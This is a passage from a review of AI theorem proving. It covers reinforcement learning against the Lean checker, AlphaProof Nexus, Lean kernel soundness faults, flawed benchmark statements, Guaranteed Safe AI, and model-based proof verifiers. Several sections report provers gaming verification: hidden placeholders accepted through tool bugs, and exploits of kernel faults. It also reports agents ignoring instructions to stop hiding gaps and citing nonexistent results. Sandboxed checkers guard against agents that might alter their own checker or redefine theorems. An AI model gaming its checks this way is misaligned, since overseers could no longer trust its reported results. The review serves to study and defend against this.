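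*Leanabell-Prover* (2025) uses a simpler method for whole proofs. For each statement, the model writes a group of proofs, and Lean checks each one to determine its reward. Training then calculates a weight for each proof by subtracting the group's average reward from the proof's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose an accepted proof earns 1, a rejected one earns 0, and one proof in eight passes. The accepted proof gets a weight of about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4, so training makes the successful proof more likely and the failures less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from that statement.

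The method therefore needs problems that the current model solves only sometimes. AlphaProof's variants can supply them when the original problem is too hard. Another system, the Self-play Theorem Prover, trains a second model to invent statements that the prover can barely prove.

Training also requires a fast verifier, because it has to check millions of attempts. Speed is seldom a problem for Lean. In *Eureka*, checking takes 9% of the running time and generation takes 86%. The verifier must also be sound, because training pushes the generator towards any weakness in it. Baba and colleagues mention bugs in Lean's tools that let invalid proofs pass, including one involving the tactic `apply?`. They guarded against these by running a full build and excluding that tactic. During training, such a bug would do the same harm as the weak specifications in Tan's experiments.

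The statements can be less exact. If a translation differs from the original problem, a proof of it is still valid and still teaches the model to use Lean. The same error is much more serious when a mathematician wants an answer to the original question.

### AlphaProof Nexus and open problems

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to questions no one had answered. Its framework, AlphaProof Nexus, supports four agents, all using Gemini 3.1 Pro to write proofs.

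| Agent | Parts |
|---|---|
| A | Independent subagents with feedback from Lean |
| B | Agent A with AlphaProof as a tool |
| C | Subagents that share a population of proof sketches |
| D | Shared sketches and AlphaProof |

In the basic version, A, a subagent edits a Lean file and receives the compiler's response after each edit. If `sorry` remains when the conversation ends, the subagent writes its lessons into the file as a comment, and the next conversation starts from that file. A separate program checks that the theorem is unchanged and that no forbidden axiom has appeared. If this check fails, the subagent goes back to the previous version of the file.

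In agents B and D, a subagent can send a single goal to AlphaProof, which may prove it, disprove it or fail to do either. A disproof shows that the current plan depends on something false. Agent D also stores these results centrally, so another subagent that reaches exactly the same goal gets the answer without a new search.

Agents C and D need a way to compare unfinished proofs, since Lean can say only whether a proof is complete. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, reads seven sketches at a time and ranks them by clarity, plausibility and novelty. The system turns the rankings into Elo ratings, like those of chess players. It then chooses which sketch to develop by the score

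q + 0.2 × √V / (v + 1),

where q is the sketch's rating scaled to between 0 and 1, v is how often the system has already chosen that sketch, and V is the total number of choices among the top 64. After 100 choices, an untried sketch gets a bonus of 2, while one chosen nine times gets only 0.2. The bonus stops the search from returning endlessly to one favourite. The ratings are only a model's opinion, but they affect only where the agent searches, and Lean still decides whether a proof is complete.

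Agent D attempted 353 open Erdős problems and solved nine, or 2.5%. Experts confirmed that the Lean statements of those nine matched the original questions. One of the nine, open since 1996, concerns the sums of a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The agent proved that these sums have lower density zero, which means that for some sequence of ever larger limits, their share of the whole numbers up to each limit approaches zero. The proof used powers of 3 and 4 that are unusually close together.

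The agent also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), or 9%. Gemini had translated the conjectures into Lean, so the agent first had to prove that each formal definition produced the sequence's first few terms. Other language models have since resolved more OEIS conjectures. In *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, a post to a mailing list for sequence enthusiasts, Tom credits Tsoukalas and colleagues with settling a number of them first.

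Each solved Erdős problem cost a few hundred dollars in computing, not counting failed attempts. If all 353 attempts had cost $300 each, the total would be nearly $12,000 per solution. The real figure may well be higher, because an unsuccessful search could continue for 3,000 conversations.

### How much the extra machinery helped

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tried the simpler agents on the nine solved problems. Agent A, which has neither AlphaProof nor a shared population, solved all nine. Agent D was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest problems, but only about half as cost-efficient as the simpler agents on most of the others. Neither AlphaProof on its own nor agent A with smaller Gemini models solved any of the nine.

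This comparison favours D because it includes only problems that D had already solved, which excludes any that A would have solved and D missed. That makes A's nine out of nine more impressive, and the result agrees with AxProverBase's finding that a strong model with compiler feedback provides most of the benefit. The researchers chose D because simpler loops had performed poorly on competition problems when they planned the study. They expect D's remaining advantage to shrink as models improve.

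They also examined the highest-rated sketches from a sample of unsolved problems. In many of them, the agent had put the whole difficulty into one lemma, closed with `sorry`, that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Telling the agent not to do this didn't stop it. Other sketches relied on lemmas that the agent described as established results, but the researchers found that no such results existed. Because these sketches looked nearly finished and were rated highly, they probably drew effort away from better ones. None could pass as a proof while a `sorry` remained.

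## What a passed formal check leaves unproved

When Lean accepts a proof, its kernel has confirmed that the proof establishes one formal statement. Anyone who relies on the result also assumes that the checking software has no bug that would let it accept an invalid proof, and that the formal statement means what they intended. If the theorem is about a program or a machine, they also assume that the formal description matches the actual program or machine. Each of these assumptions has failed in practice.

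### Proofs that rest on a placeholder

A common test for a Lean proof is that the file compiles and does not contain the word `sorry`. This word is a placeholder that brings in an axiom, `sorryAx`, from which Lean can derive anything. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) applied a stricter test. For every proof that compiled, they had Lean list the axioms behind the theorem, and they discarded the proof if `sorryAx` was among them.

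They audited three small provers on four benchmarks. Two of the provers lost nothing, but DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B lost a large share of its solutions on PutnamBench, which had 659 problems in this version:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| Plain sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
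| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |

The tree search found more false proofs than plain sampling, 11 versus 4 with the smaller budget and 19 versus 8 with the larger one. But it also found more valid proofs, and with 128 attempts the share of proofs that were false was almost the same for both methods (43% and 44%). Vamshi and Yang don't blame the search procedure, and these single runs aren't strong evidence that it is at fault.

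The audit has a clearer effect on the measured benefit of extra attempts. Quadrupling the budget for plain sampling appeared to add five solved problems before the audit, but only one after it. Most of the apparent gain came from false acceptances, as with weak unit tests.

*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes three earlier cases from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, one on MiniF2F and two on PutnamBench. The fault was in Lean's front end, which turns the text of a proof into the detailed version that the kernel checks. The tactic `apply?`, which is meant only to suggest a next step, closed a goal with a hidden placeholder. A second error then made Lean drop the theorem before the usual warning appeared and before the kernel received it, so the kernel itself made no mistake. One of the PutnamBench problems is to prove an inequality about a matrix whose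 entries are all 1 or −1, and the model used `apply?` for the inequality itself.

Lean's developers fixed this fault in version 4.20.0. Vamshi and Yang ran version 4.15.0 and confirmed that proofs of this type still depended on `sorryAx`. Comparing two provers' scores therefore requires knowing which version of Lean checked the proofs and whether anyone looked at the axioms the proofs depended on.

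### Checking a proof from an untrusted source

An agent with full control of its own computer could do more than leave a hidden gap. It could alter its copy of Lean, prove an easier theorem under the same name, or change a definition so that the theorem becomes trivial. Comparator, a checker from the organisation that develops Lean, allows for an author who tries all of this. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, use it to judge attempts on Epoch AI's 68 Erdős problems. Their procedure has six steps:

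1. The benchmark's maintainers supply a trusted file with the exact statement.
2. The agent works in its own container, and only the text of its proof leaves that container.
3. Comparator compiles the trusted file and the submission in isolated sandboxes, because a Lean file can run arbitrary code while it compiles.
4. Comparator checks that the two theorems are identical, along with every definition they depend on.
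5. It lists the axioms behind the submitted proof and permits only Lean's three standard ones. This rules out `sorry`, new axioms, and a tactic that trusts Lean's compiler instead of the kernel.
6. It replays the whole submission through the kernel from scratch and ignores the outcome of the agent's own compilation.

Step 5 alone would have rejected the false proofs in Vamshi and Yang's audit, since they used the same test.

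SafeVerify, an older and independent tool, makes the same comparisons. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) ran it on attempts at the 492 integer-sequence conjectures from the AlphaProof Nexus study. The agent, the compilation of its proof, and SafeVerify each ran in a separate container, so code hidden in a proof could not reach SafeVerify. SafeVerify accepted 147 solutions from Claude Opus 4.8. Adamczewski then ran Comparator on the same model's submissions, and the count fell to 144. The two tools gave different results for seven proofs. Comparator did not confirm the solutions to five conjectures whose Lean statements had an unusual defect, and it accepted two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of computing resources.

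The trusted base still contains the kernel, the checking tool, the isolation around it and the statement that somebody supplied as correct.

These precautions also help strangers work together. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than fifty contributors settled about 22 million questions of whether one algebraic law implies another. The project's scripts replayed each contribution through the kernel and ran a partly independent checker, lean4lean. The organisers banned tactics that rely on outside tools, and cited AI-generated proofs that exploit a fault as one reason for extra care.

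### Faults in the kernel

A replay is reliable only if the kernel that performs it is sound. Between 22 July and 14 September 2026, Lean's developers fixed eight soundness faults in and around the kernel.

| Release | Soundness faults fixed | Who found them | Effect on users of Comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | 1 | Patrick Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | 1 | Ramana Kumar | False proofs could pass |
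| 4.33.0 (10 August) | 3 more | Not named | False proofs could pass through one of them |
| 4.34.0 (14 September) | 3 | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, with internal models | A risk for anyone checking untrusted proofs |

The release notes from Lean (2026) play down the July fault that Hulin found. Exploiting it required hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had simpler ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator keeps such code out of the kernel's process.

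The fault Kumar found was more serious because a proof could exploit it even through Comparator, as Lean's notes for 4.32.2 confirm. The kernel left out part of a check on certain nested definitions. skybrian, in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes the developers' account. On 25 July, Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem in number theory, made with AI assistance and free of `sorry`. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the fault. The developers had a fix within an hour. Lean's notes for 4.33.0 list another fault that got past Comparator, along with several that it stopped.

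A second kernel, written independently, gives some protection because two programs seldom share a bug. The kernel nanoda did not have the fault behind the false Collatz proof, but it had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both. In September, according to Lean's notes for 4.34.0, nanoda also accepted the false proof that exploited one of Selsam's three faults. A second kernel therefore guards well against accidents but less well against a search that can test candidate proofs on both kernels.

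Language models contributed to at least five of the eight discoveries, if the Collatz proof counts. They also found a fault further from the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean's editor marking a nonsensical proof as correct because the compiled version of a function that cuts pieces out of text did not match its logical definition. Trail of Bits found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to test a code review method.

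All three September faults needed deliberately constructed input, so they posed little risk to mathematicians checking their own work. Such faults matter more when accepted proofs also train the generator. Kernel faults are easy to correct for afterwards, because anyone can replay old proofs through the repaired kernel, and a false proof that depended on the fault will fail.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

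Suppose a mathematician asks whether any whole numbers x, y and z satisfy

1/x³ + 1/y³ = 1/z³.

There are none. Multiplying both sides by x³y³z³ gives (yz)³ + (xz)³ = (xy)³, and Fermat's Last Theorem says that two positive cubes never add up to a third. Yet a direct translation of the question into Lean has a one-line proof that the numbers exist:

`theorem cubes : ∃ x y z : ℕ, 1/(x:ℚ)^3 + 1/(y:ℚ)^3 = 1/(z:ℚ)^3 := ⟨0, 0, 0, by norm_num⟩`

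Every function in Lean must return some value for every input, and Mathlib sets the result of division by zero to 0. With x = y = z = 0, the equation becomes 0 + 0 = 0. On paper, nobody needs to exclude zero because 1/0 is undefined. In Lean, the author has to add the conditions x > 0, y > 0 and z > 0, which correctly make the statement false. If the trusted statement also omits these conditions, the theorem passes every step of Comparator's procedure.

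Other operations have similar default values. Subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, and so does taking the real square root of −1. In *ProofVMM*, Mickus and Petkevičius (2026) report a case involving 12^(1/7), which is about 1.43. Lean treated the exponent as whole-number division, rounded it down to 0, and could then prove that the expression equals 1.

Contradictory assumptions have an even broader effect because any conclusion follows from them. An early version of a problem in the CombiBench benchmark concerned an endless repeating word with shortest period N. The Lean statement required that no number below N be a period. No word could meet this requirement, because 0 counted as a period: shifting a word by 0 places never changes it. A prover could therefore derive the conclusion without doing any of the intended mathematics.

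### How common wrong statements are

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such defects in 13 released versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. Some of their programs look for risky operations, such as division, and try to prove that the problem's assumptions make each operation safe. If the proof attempt fails, they flag the operation. Other programs search for counterexamples and contradictory assumptions.

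The search produced 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, but 398 come with a machine-checkable certificate, such as values for which the theorem is false. Neither total gives an error rate, because many of the versions share problems. FormalMath, counted once, had 141 certified findings for 5,560 problems, or about 2.5 per hundred. ProverBench had 208 for 325 problems, but 199 of those came from a single check for axioms and placeholders in the files.

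These programs can't detect when a translator has left out an assumption or half of the question. For instance, the Lean version of a ProofNet exercise about finite-dimensional spaces omits "finite-dimensional". Language models can look for this kind of error, but they raise many false alarms. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, while only 24% of its alarms were correct, so somebody who understands the mathematics still has to read what it flags.

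Wrong statements can raise or lower a benchmark score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues took 20 statements with certified defects that made them unprovable and corrected them by hand. Two provers had solved none of the originals. After the corrections, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. But pass rates fell when they tested provers on a version of ProofNet whose weakened statements had been repaired.

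Progress counts on large projects can mislead in the same way. Mickus and Petkevičius audited ten linked projects that seek algorithms for multiplying n-bit integers in about n(log n)^(1−κ) steps, each for its own κ above zero. The platform marked five projects as Proved, but only three of them established their full claim. The other two covered special cases with fixed numbers. One auditor made these judgements, and a second might judge differently.

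Mickus also worked with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on one of the unfinished missions. The model produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none of them brought the open goal any closer. Two of them are true but describe the wrong object, because the model mistook 1,152, the number of coefficients in a polynomial, for the number of input vectors.

Even when a formal statement is accurate, a checked proof can settle less than the count of solved problems suggests. Tsoukalas and colleagues' nine Erdős results belong to seven numbered problems, four of which Adamczewski and Bloom consider unambiguously resolved. One of the other three asks about the "density" of a set without specifying which definition applies. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third.

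The final statement is usually much shorter than the proof, so human attention is best spent there. Levent Alpöge's Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Claude and announced in November 2026, is about 17.4 million lines long. According to Mickus and Petkevičius, mathematicians and Lean's developers did not read it line by line. They used Comparator and another tool to confirm that the theorem and its definitions matched Mathlib's version of the hypothesis, and they ran two checkers over the whole proof. Errors of meaning inside the proof do no harm, because the kernel accepts a step only if it supports the final theorem.

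That method needs a formal statement that experts already accept. For a new result, somebody has to write one and compare it with the paper. Mickus and Petkevičius cite an analysis by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen of an automatically translated Navier–Stokes proof. The Lean version changed the paper's assumptions about derivatives. The analysis also proves that no general procedure can decide whether a translation keeps the original meaning.

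### A proved program on an unproved runtime

Programs add another source of error, because a proof describes code in the abstract but a computer has to run it. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) relays the results of using Claude to heavily test a program with Lean proofs of correctness. In 105 million runs, the application's own code never read or wrote memory that it shouldn't, but the test found two bugs. One let an attacker put the program out of service, which no specification ruled out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program depends on.

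Neither bug was in the code that the proofs covered, so a commenter on Hacker News objected to the title. That is a fair defence of the proofs, but a person whose program crashes has the same problem either way, and had no reason to think they were also trusting the runtime.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes using this kind of verification to decide what AI systems may do in the physical world. A world model describes mathematically how a system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier must then prove that the system meets the specification within the model, or prove a limit on the probability that it doesn't. When this is applied to single outputs, a plan without such a proof never takes effect.

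Suppose an AI controls the heater of a chemical tank that is at 60°C and must stay at or below 80°C. According to the world model, each minute of heating raises the temperature by between 1 and 2 degrees. If the AI proposes eight minutes of heating, the worst case is 76°C, so the verifier approves. If it proposes twelve minutes, the verifier refuses because the worst case is 84°C, even though twelve minutes would probably be safe, since an average rise of 1.5 degrees a minute leads to 78°C.

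The best argument for the proposal is that a proof covers every situation in the model, including those that no tester thought of. This matters more as AI systems become capable enough to behave differently when they are being tested. As in any generator-verifier system, nobody has to trust the neural network that proposes the action. The network can also do much of the work of writing models and proofs, so better AI should make verification less laborious. Regulators already hold the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants to this standard, expecting them to show that serious failures are sufficiently rare.

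Critics doubt that anyone can supply the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs are about symbols, and that the most worrying threats involve systems too complex to model or measure well enough. An engineer can find out how fast a tank heats up, but certifying that a new molecule is harmless would require a model that predicts its effects in a human body. For a political message, the model would have to predict how millions of people will react to it and to each other.

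A small calculation shows how much depends on the model. Let ε be the proven limit on the chance of harm while the model holds, and δ the chance that the model doesn't hold. The overall chance of harm is then at most

ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a thousand, the total is about one in a thousand, and a stronger proof would hardly change it. In the tank example, a stuck valve might raise the temperature by 3 degrees a minute. The tank would then reach 84°C by the end of the approved eight minutes, even though the proof is correct. Engineers can estimate δ only from measurements and experience, which brings back some of the uncertainty that the proof was meant to remove.

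Dalrymple, Nora Ammann and other proponents reply that a useful model need not be exact or describe the whole world. It can include wide margins and unknown influences, and the proof then has to hold for all of them. Sensors can check the model's predictions against events and switch control to a simple backup system when the two diverge. A formal model's assumptions are also written down, so other people can dispute them.

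This reply works well for the tank. Allowing for 3 degrees a minute would cover the stuck valve, though it would cut the longest permitted heating time from ten minutes to six. The reply works less well for the molecule and the message, because nobody knows how wide the margins would have to be and no backup system can recall either of them after release. The proposal therefore looks most promising for equipment whose behaviour engineers can measure and whose actions they can interrupt, but many of the dangers that motivate it don't involve such equipment.

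### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme, set up by Dalrymple, to develop these ideas. The original plan dates from early 2024. According to Ammann in *Safeguarded AI*, it aimed to show that frontier AI could have real economic impact in business and in safety-critical fields.

The programme changed direction in November 2025. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) gives the speed of AI progress as the reason. ARIA had planned to invest in specialised AI systems that would use the programme's mathematical tools, but it decided that broadening the tools would achieve more. It cancelled the programme's Technical Area 2, which ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page describes as support for a general-purpose workflow. Dalrymple has since become a technical advisor, and Ammann is now programme director.

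ARIA says it is now building a broader toolkit for mathematical assurance and demonstrating its value in cybersecurity. ARIA gave the pace of AI as its reason, but cybersecurity also avoids much of the modelling problem. Most of what a verifier has to model there is software, and the source code is already a precise description of it. Hardware and users are harder to model.

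## Proofs checked by another language model

Lean contains only a tiny part of the mathematics that research papers build on. Several groups therefore run the whole loop in ordinary mathematical language and use a language model as the verifier. Such a verifier can accept wrong proofs and reject correct ones, and GPT-4 made both kinds of mistake when it judged its own plans. People therefore still have to check the proofs it accepts.

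### Aletheia

*Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent with three parts. A generator writes a proof, a verifier looks for flaws, and a reviser tries to repair them. All three use the same Gemini model. The loop stops when the verifier approves a proof or the attempts run out.

The verification step checks the finished proof separately from the reasoning that produced it. Feng and colleagues found that this helps the model notice flaws it missed while writing. They suggest this may be because training rewards the model for guessing or bluffing, or because a long chain of reasoning makes a wrong conclusion look better supported than it is.

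Aletheia can also report that it found no solution. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it answered fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of those answers were right. Google DeepMind (2026) puts Aletheia's overall score at roughly 46%, compared with a peak of about 38% for Gemini Deep Think, the reasoning system it is built on. Feng and colleagues suspect that many mathematicians would accept fewer answers if more of them were correct, because experts have little time to check them.

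Web search has made the model's citation errors harder to spot. With search, the model usually cites real papers but may misstate what they prove, whereas without it the model invented papers. In one answer, it relied on a "classical result" that it attributed to a 1976 paper by Galambos, but the paper does not contain that result.

### Seven hundred Erdős problems

In December 2025, Aletheia spent a week on the 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's online database of Erdős problems then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give the count at each stage:

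| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
| Answers the model verifier passed | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade as right or wrong | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended question | 13 |
| Answers that seemed to be new | 5 |

The verifier filtered out 488 problems that the mathematicians would otherwise have had to check, but 137 of the 200 graded answers (68.5%) had fundamental flaws. Another 12 were too ambiguous to grade, for instance because the question was open-ended. Mathematicians who were mostly not specialists in the relevant areas quickly narrowed the answers to 27 candidates, which specialists then examined closely.

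Fifty answers were technically correct but missed the point of the question. Most of these misreadings arose because some technical terms have more than one accepted meaning, and nobody had given Aletheia the database's definitions. Other problems contained mistakes. For example, Aletheia correctly answered problem 75 as Erdős had written it in one 1995 paper, but he had left out a condition there.

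Of the 13 useful answers, Aletheia found five in the literature. It apparently worked out another three itself, but they had already been published. Of the remaining five, two settled a whole problem and three settled part of one. The later paper on Aletheia reclassifies one of these five, on problem 935, as a rediscovery, which leaves four.

One new result was on Problem 654, which asks whether, among n points in the plane with no four on a circle, some point must have nearly n different distances to the others. Aletheia put half the points on the vertical axis, at plus or minus powers of 3, and half on the horizontal axis, at plus or minus powers of 2. From any point on one axis, the points on the other form mirror-image pairs at equal distances. No point therefore has more than about three quarters of n different distances, so the answer is no. Elsewhere Erdős had also required that no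 three points lie on a line, which this arrangement violates. Aletheia answered that version too, but incorrectly, so its verifier passed a correct proof and an incorrect one in the same output.

The specialists judged that none of the new results merited a research paper by itself. The most interesting one, on problem 1051, shows that a certain kind of infinite sum with rapidly shrinking terms is always irrational. Kevin Barreto, one of the study's mathematicians, formalised it in Lean, and a team working with Aletheia and Deep Think later wrote a paper generalising it.

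### Why 13 of 700 is not a success rate

Aletheia returned 212 answers, and people picked out the 13 good ones. For someone using Aletheia without those people, 13 of the 200 graded answers (6.5%) is a more relevant figure than 13 of 700 (1.9%).

The 700 problems are also a poor measure of difficulty because they mix solved, neglected, misprinted and very hard problems. "Open" in the database means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and found none. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) had already reported finding published solutions to ten problems not previously marked as solved. At least eight of Aletheia's 13 had also been solved already, and one of them, problem 397, closely resembles a question from a 2012 selection test for China's school olympiad team. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems Aletheia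 answered had stayed open because they were obscure, not difficult.

The counts are also uncertain. Nobody graded the attempts at the other 488 problems, so the verifier may have rejected some correct proofs. The number of new results is an upper limit, and it fell from nine as the mathematicians searched the literature. Comparing these results with those of AlphaProof Nexus, which solved nine of 353 problems in Lean, would also be misleading because that agent used a newer model and a different selection of problems.

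Feng and colleagues also gave the 13 problems to Deep Think, with about twice the computing power per problem, and it solved eight. This suggests that the separate verifier helps, but the comparison favours Aletheia because it includes only problems Aletheia had solved.

### Results on better-posed questions

Aletheia did better on FirstProof, a set of ten research-level problems that mathematicians had solved but whose solutions they had not yet published. Feng and colleagues ran it twice with newer Gemini models. Both runs returned answers to the same six problems and nothing for the other four. Most of the experts consulted judged four of the six answers correct in one run and five in the other. The paper's headline result of six correct answers counts the better of the two answers to each problem, so a person must be able to tell which is better.

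Three of these 12 answers were therefore wrong (25%), compared with 68.5% on the Erdős problems. Clearer questions and stronger models could both explain the improvement. The experts still did not always agree. On problem 8, five of seven accepted the better answer.

*QED* (2026) reports a stricter verifier. It keeps the prover and verifier in separate contexts so that the verifier does not inherit the prover's reasoning. It also requires the prover to mark the key original step, because models tend to write out the easy parts of a proof and skip the hardest one. On research problems proposed by experts, the verifier accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and the experts agreed that all 17 were correct. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even if 16% of the proofs the verifier accepts were wrong, 17 accepted proofs would all be correct about one time in twenty.

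### What makes a model a good verifier

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 language models as both generators and verifiers. They used 2,347 mathematics problems, along with questions on general knowledge and reasoning. All the questions had known answers, which the researchers hid from the verifiers and used to grade their verdicts.

Verifiers rejected correct answers more often on harder problems, but their ability to catch wrong answers showed no clear trend with difficulty. One likely reason is that a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares the results. On a hard problem, its own solution is more likely to be wrong, so it can reject a correct answer.

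The generator's strength mainly affected how often the verifier accepted wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B, acting as verifier, caught 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, whereas a strong model can make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it. Suppose half of a generator's answers are right and the verifier accepts every right one. By the formula for imperfect verifiers, 76% of accepted answers are right if the verifier catches 68% of the errors, but only 55% are right if it catches 17%.

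A stronger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty. Replacing the small Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o as the verifier added little when the generator was strong or the problems were very hard. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected) levelled off at around 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A verifier can narrow the gap between weaker and stronger generators because weaker ones make more obvious mistakes. Without a verifier, Gemma2-9B trailed Gemma2-27B by 10.3 percentage points. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the gap shrank by 75.5%, to 2.5 points. This result comes from 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, which the tested models solved 70–80% of the time on average. Across the full problem sets, the gap narrowed by more than 30% for most pairs of models.

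Aletheia's Erdős run used a strong generator on hard problems, the conditions in which Zhou and colleagues' verifiers helped least. Zhou and colleagues tested older models on questions with short final answers, so their percentages may not apply to research proofs. But the pattern is a reason to expect that a better generator will not make human review easier, since the remaining mistakes may be harder to find.

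### Bolzano: 3,800 attempts

Bolzano (Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues, 2026), an open-source system from Charles University in Prague, works on open problems from research papers. AI agents extracted the problems, added the necessary definitions and dropped any that had already been solved. A prover then worked on each problem for two or four rounds. After each round, a verifier criticised the work and updated a shared record of notes and proofs. None of these models could search the web or run code while solving a problem.

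The shared record lets later rounds build on earlier ones, but it can also preserve mistakes. If the verifier accepts a false lemma, later calls may repeat it in increasingly confident terms. Zámečník and colleagues therefore don't treat a finished run as evidence of a solution. Another language model checks each promising result against the original paper, including its assumptions and conventions, and looks for gaps in the proof. Some results go through a further audit to check whether the source poses the problem and whether the proof is substantially correct.

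| Source of the problems | Attempts | Promising | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New papers on combinatorics and algorithms | 1,600 | 250 | about 90 |
| Papers accepted to STOC 2026, a computer science conference | 420 | 41 | 4 confirmed |
| Earlier theoretical computer science papers | 900 | 57 | about 40 |
| Work linked to a combinatorics workshop | 880 | 137 | about 80 |
| Total | 3,800 | 485 | 214 |

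The four STOC results have the strongest support. Zámečník and colleagues checked them and sent them to the source papers' authors, who confirmed them, though for two they reviewed only the main idea and not the full proof. The other 210 are estimates based partly on language models' judgements, although feedback from many of the papers' authors suggests that they are reasonable. Four of 41 isn't a success rate, because the researchers list only the results they checked carefully.

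One confirmed result is a polynomial inequality in two variables, with rational coefficients, that has exactly one solution. That solution is irrational, so the inequality's solvability can't be proved by giving a pair of fractions.

Human review also found missing assumptions, invalid arguments, rediscoveries, and proofs of weaker statements than those posed in the paper. Bolzano has a practical advantage over the Erdős study because many of the people who posed its questions can still be reached by email. They know what they meant and can often recognise known results, and identifying those took the most effort in the Erdős study.

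### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. OpenAI estimated that each result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro use (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*). A specialist who needed only one day per manuscript would take about three working years to read them all.

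Some of the results had no formal proof, and OpenAI warned in its notes that these might contain errors. It withdrew the first three manuscripts a day after release. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on.

It is unclear whether any of these three came with machine-checkable proof code, but probably none had a complete and faithful formal proof, because Lean would have rejected the wrong sign.

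One day was far too short for anyone to review all 722 manuscripts, so the three withdrawals don't establish an error rate of 0.4%. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes that included repaired proofs and corrected statements. OpenAI described this as the normal, iterative course of research. A group of professional mathematicians campaigning against AI's influence on their field objected that nobody had asked for the work, and called the release a display of power. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that even the mathematicians advising OpenAI described the release as "the beginning, not the completion".

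### Formalise or read?

Formalising a proof takes computing power, and sometimes weeks of human work if Lean lacks the necessary definitions, while expert review takes time from the few people who know the subject. Computing power is much easier to expand than the supply of experts, so formalising is increasingly the better way to check thousands of AI-written proofs. A failed attempt is hard to interpret, though, because either the proof or its translation into Lean may be at fault.

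In the Erdős study, complete and faithful formal checks would have removed the 137 flawed answers. But the mathematicians found it harder to tell whether a solution was already known than whether it was correct, and formal checking doesn't help with that. It also doesn't show that a proof answers the intended question. In *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) therefore ask for separate evidence of correctness, faithfulness to the problem and originality.

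OpenAI's earlier release, in August 2026, contained results on ten open problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) records that all ten had Lean certificates. Experts still accused the company of research misconduct, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026). OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the results' correctness and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians.

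Model verifiers can reduce the work of formalising proofs by selecting which ones to translate. In *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), an agent called Rethlas writes and checks a proof in ordinary language, and a second agent, Archon, translates it into Lean only if it passes. On the Erdős list, this order would have meant translating 212 answers instead of 700. A quick human check of the question and the literature before translation could shorten the list further. Results that other papers depend on should be translated first. For example, a formal check of the construction with the sign error could have caught the fault in all three of OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts.

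## AlphaEvolve and the search for better programs

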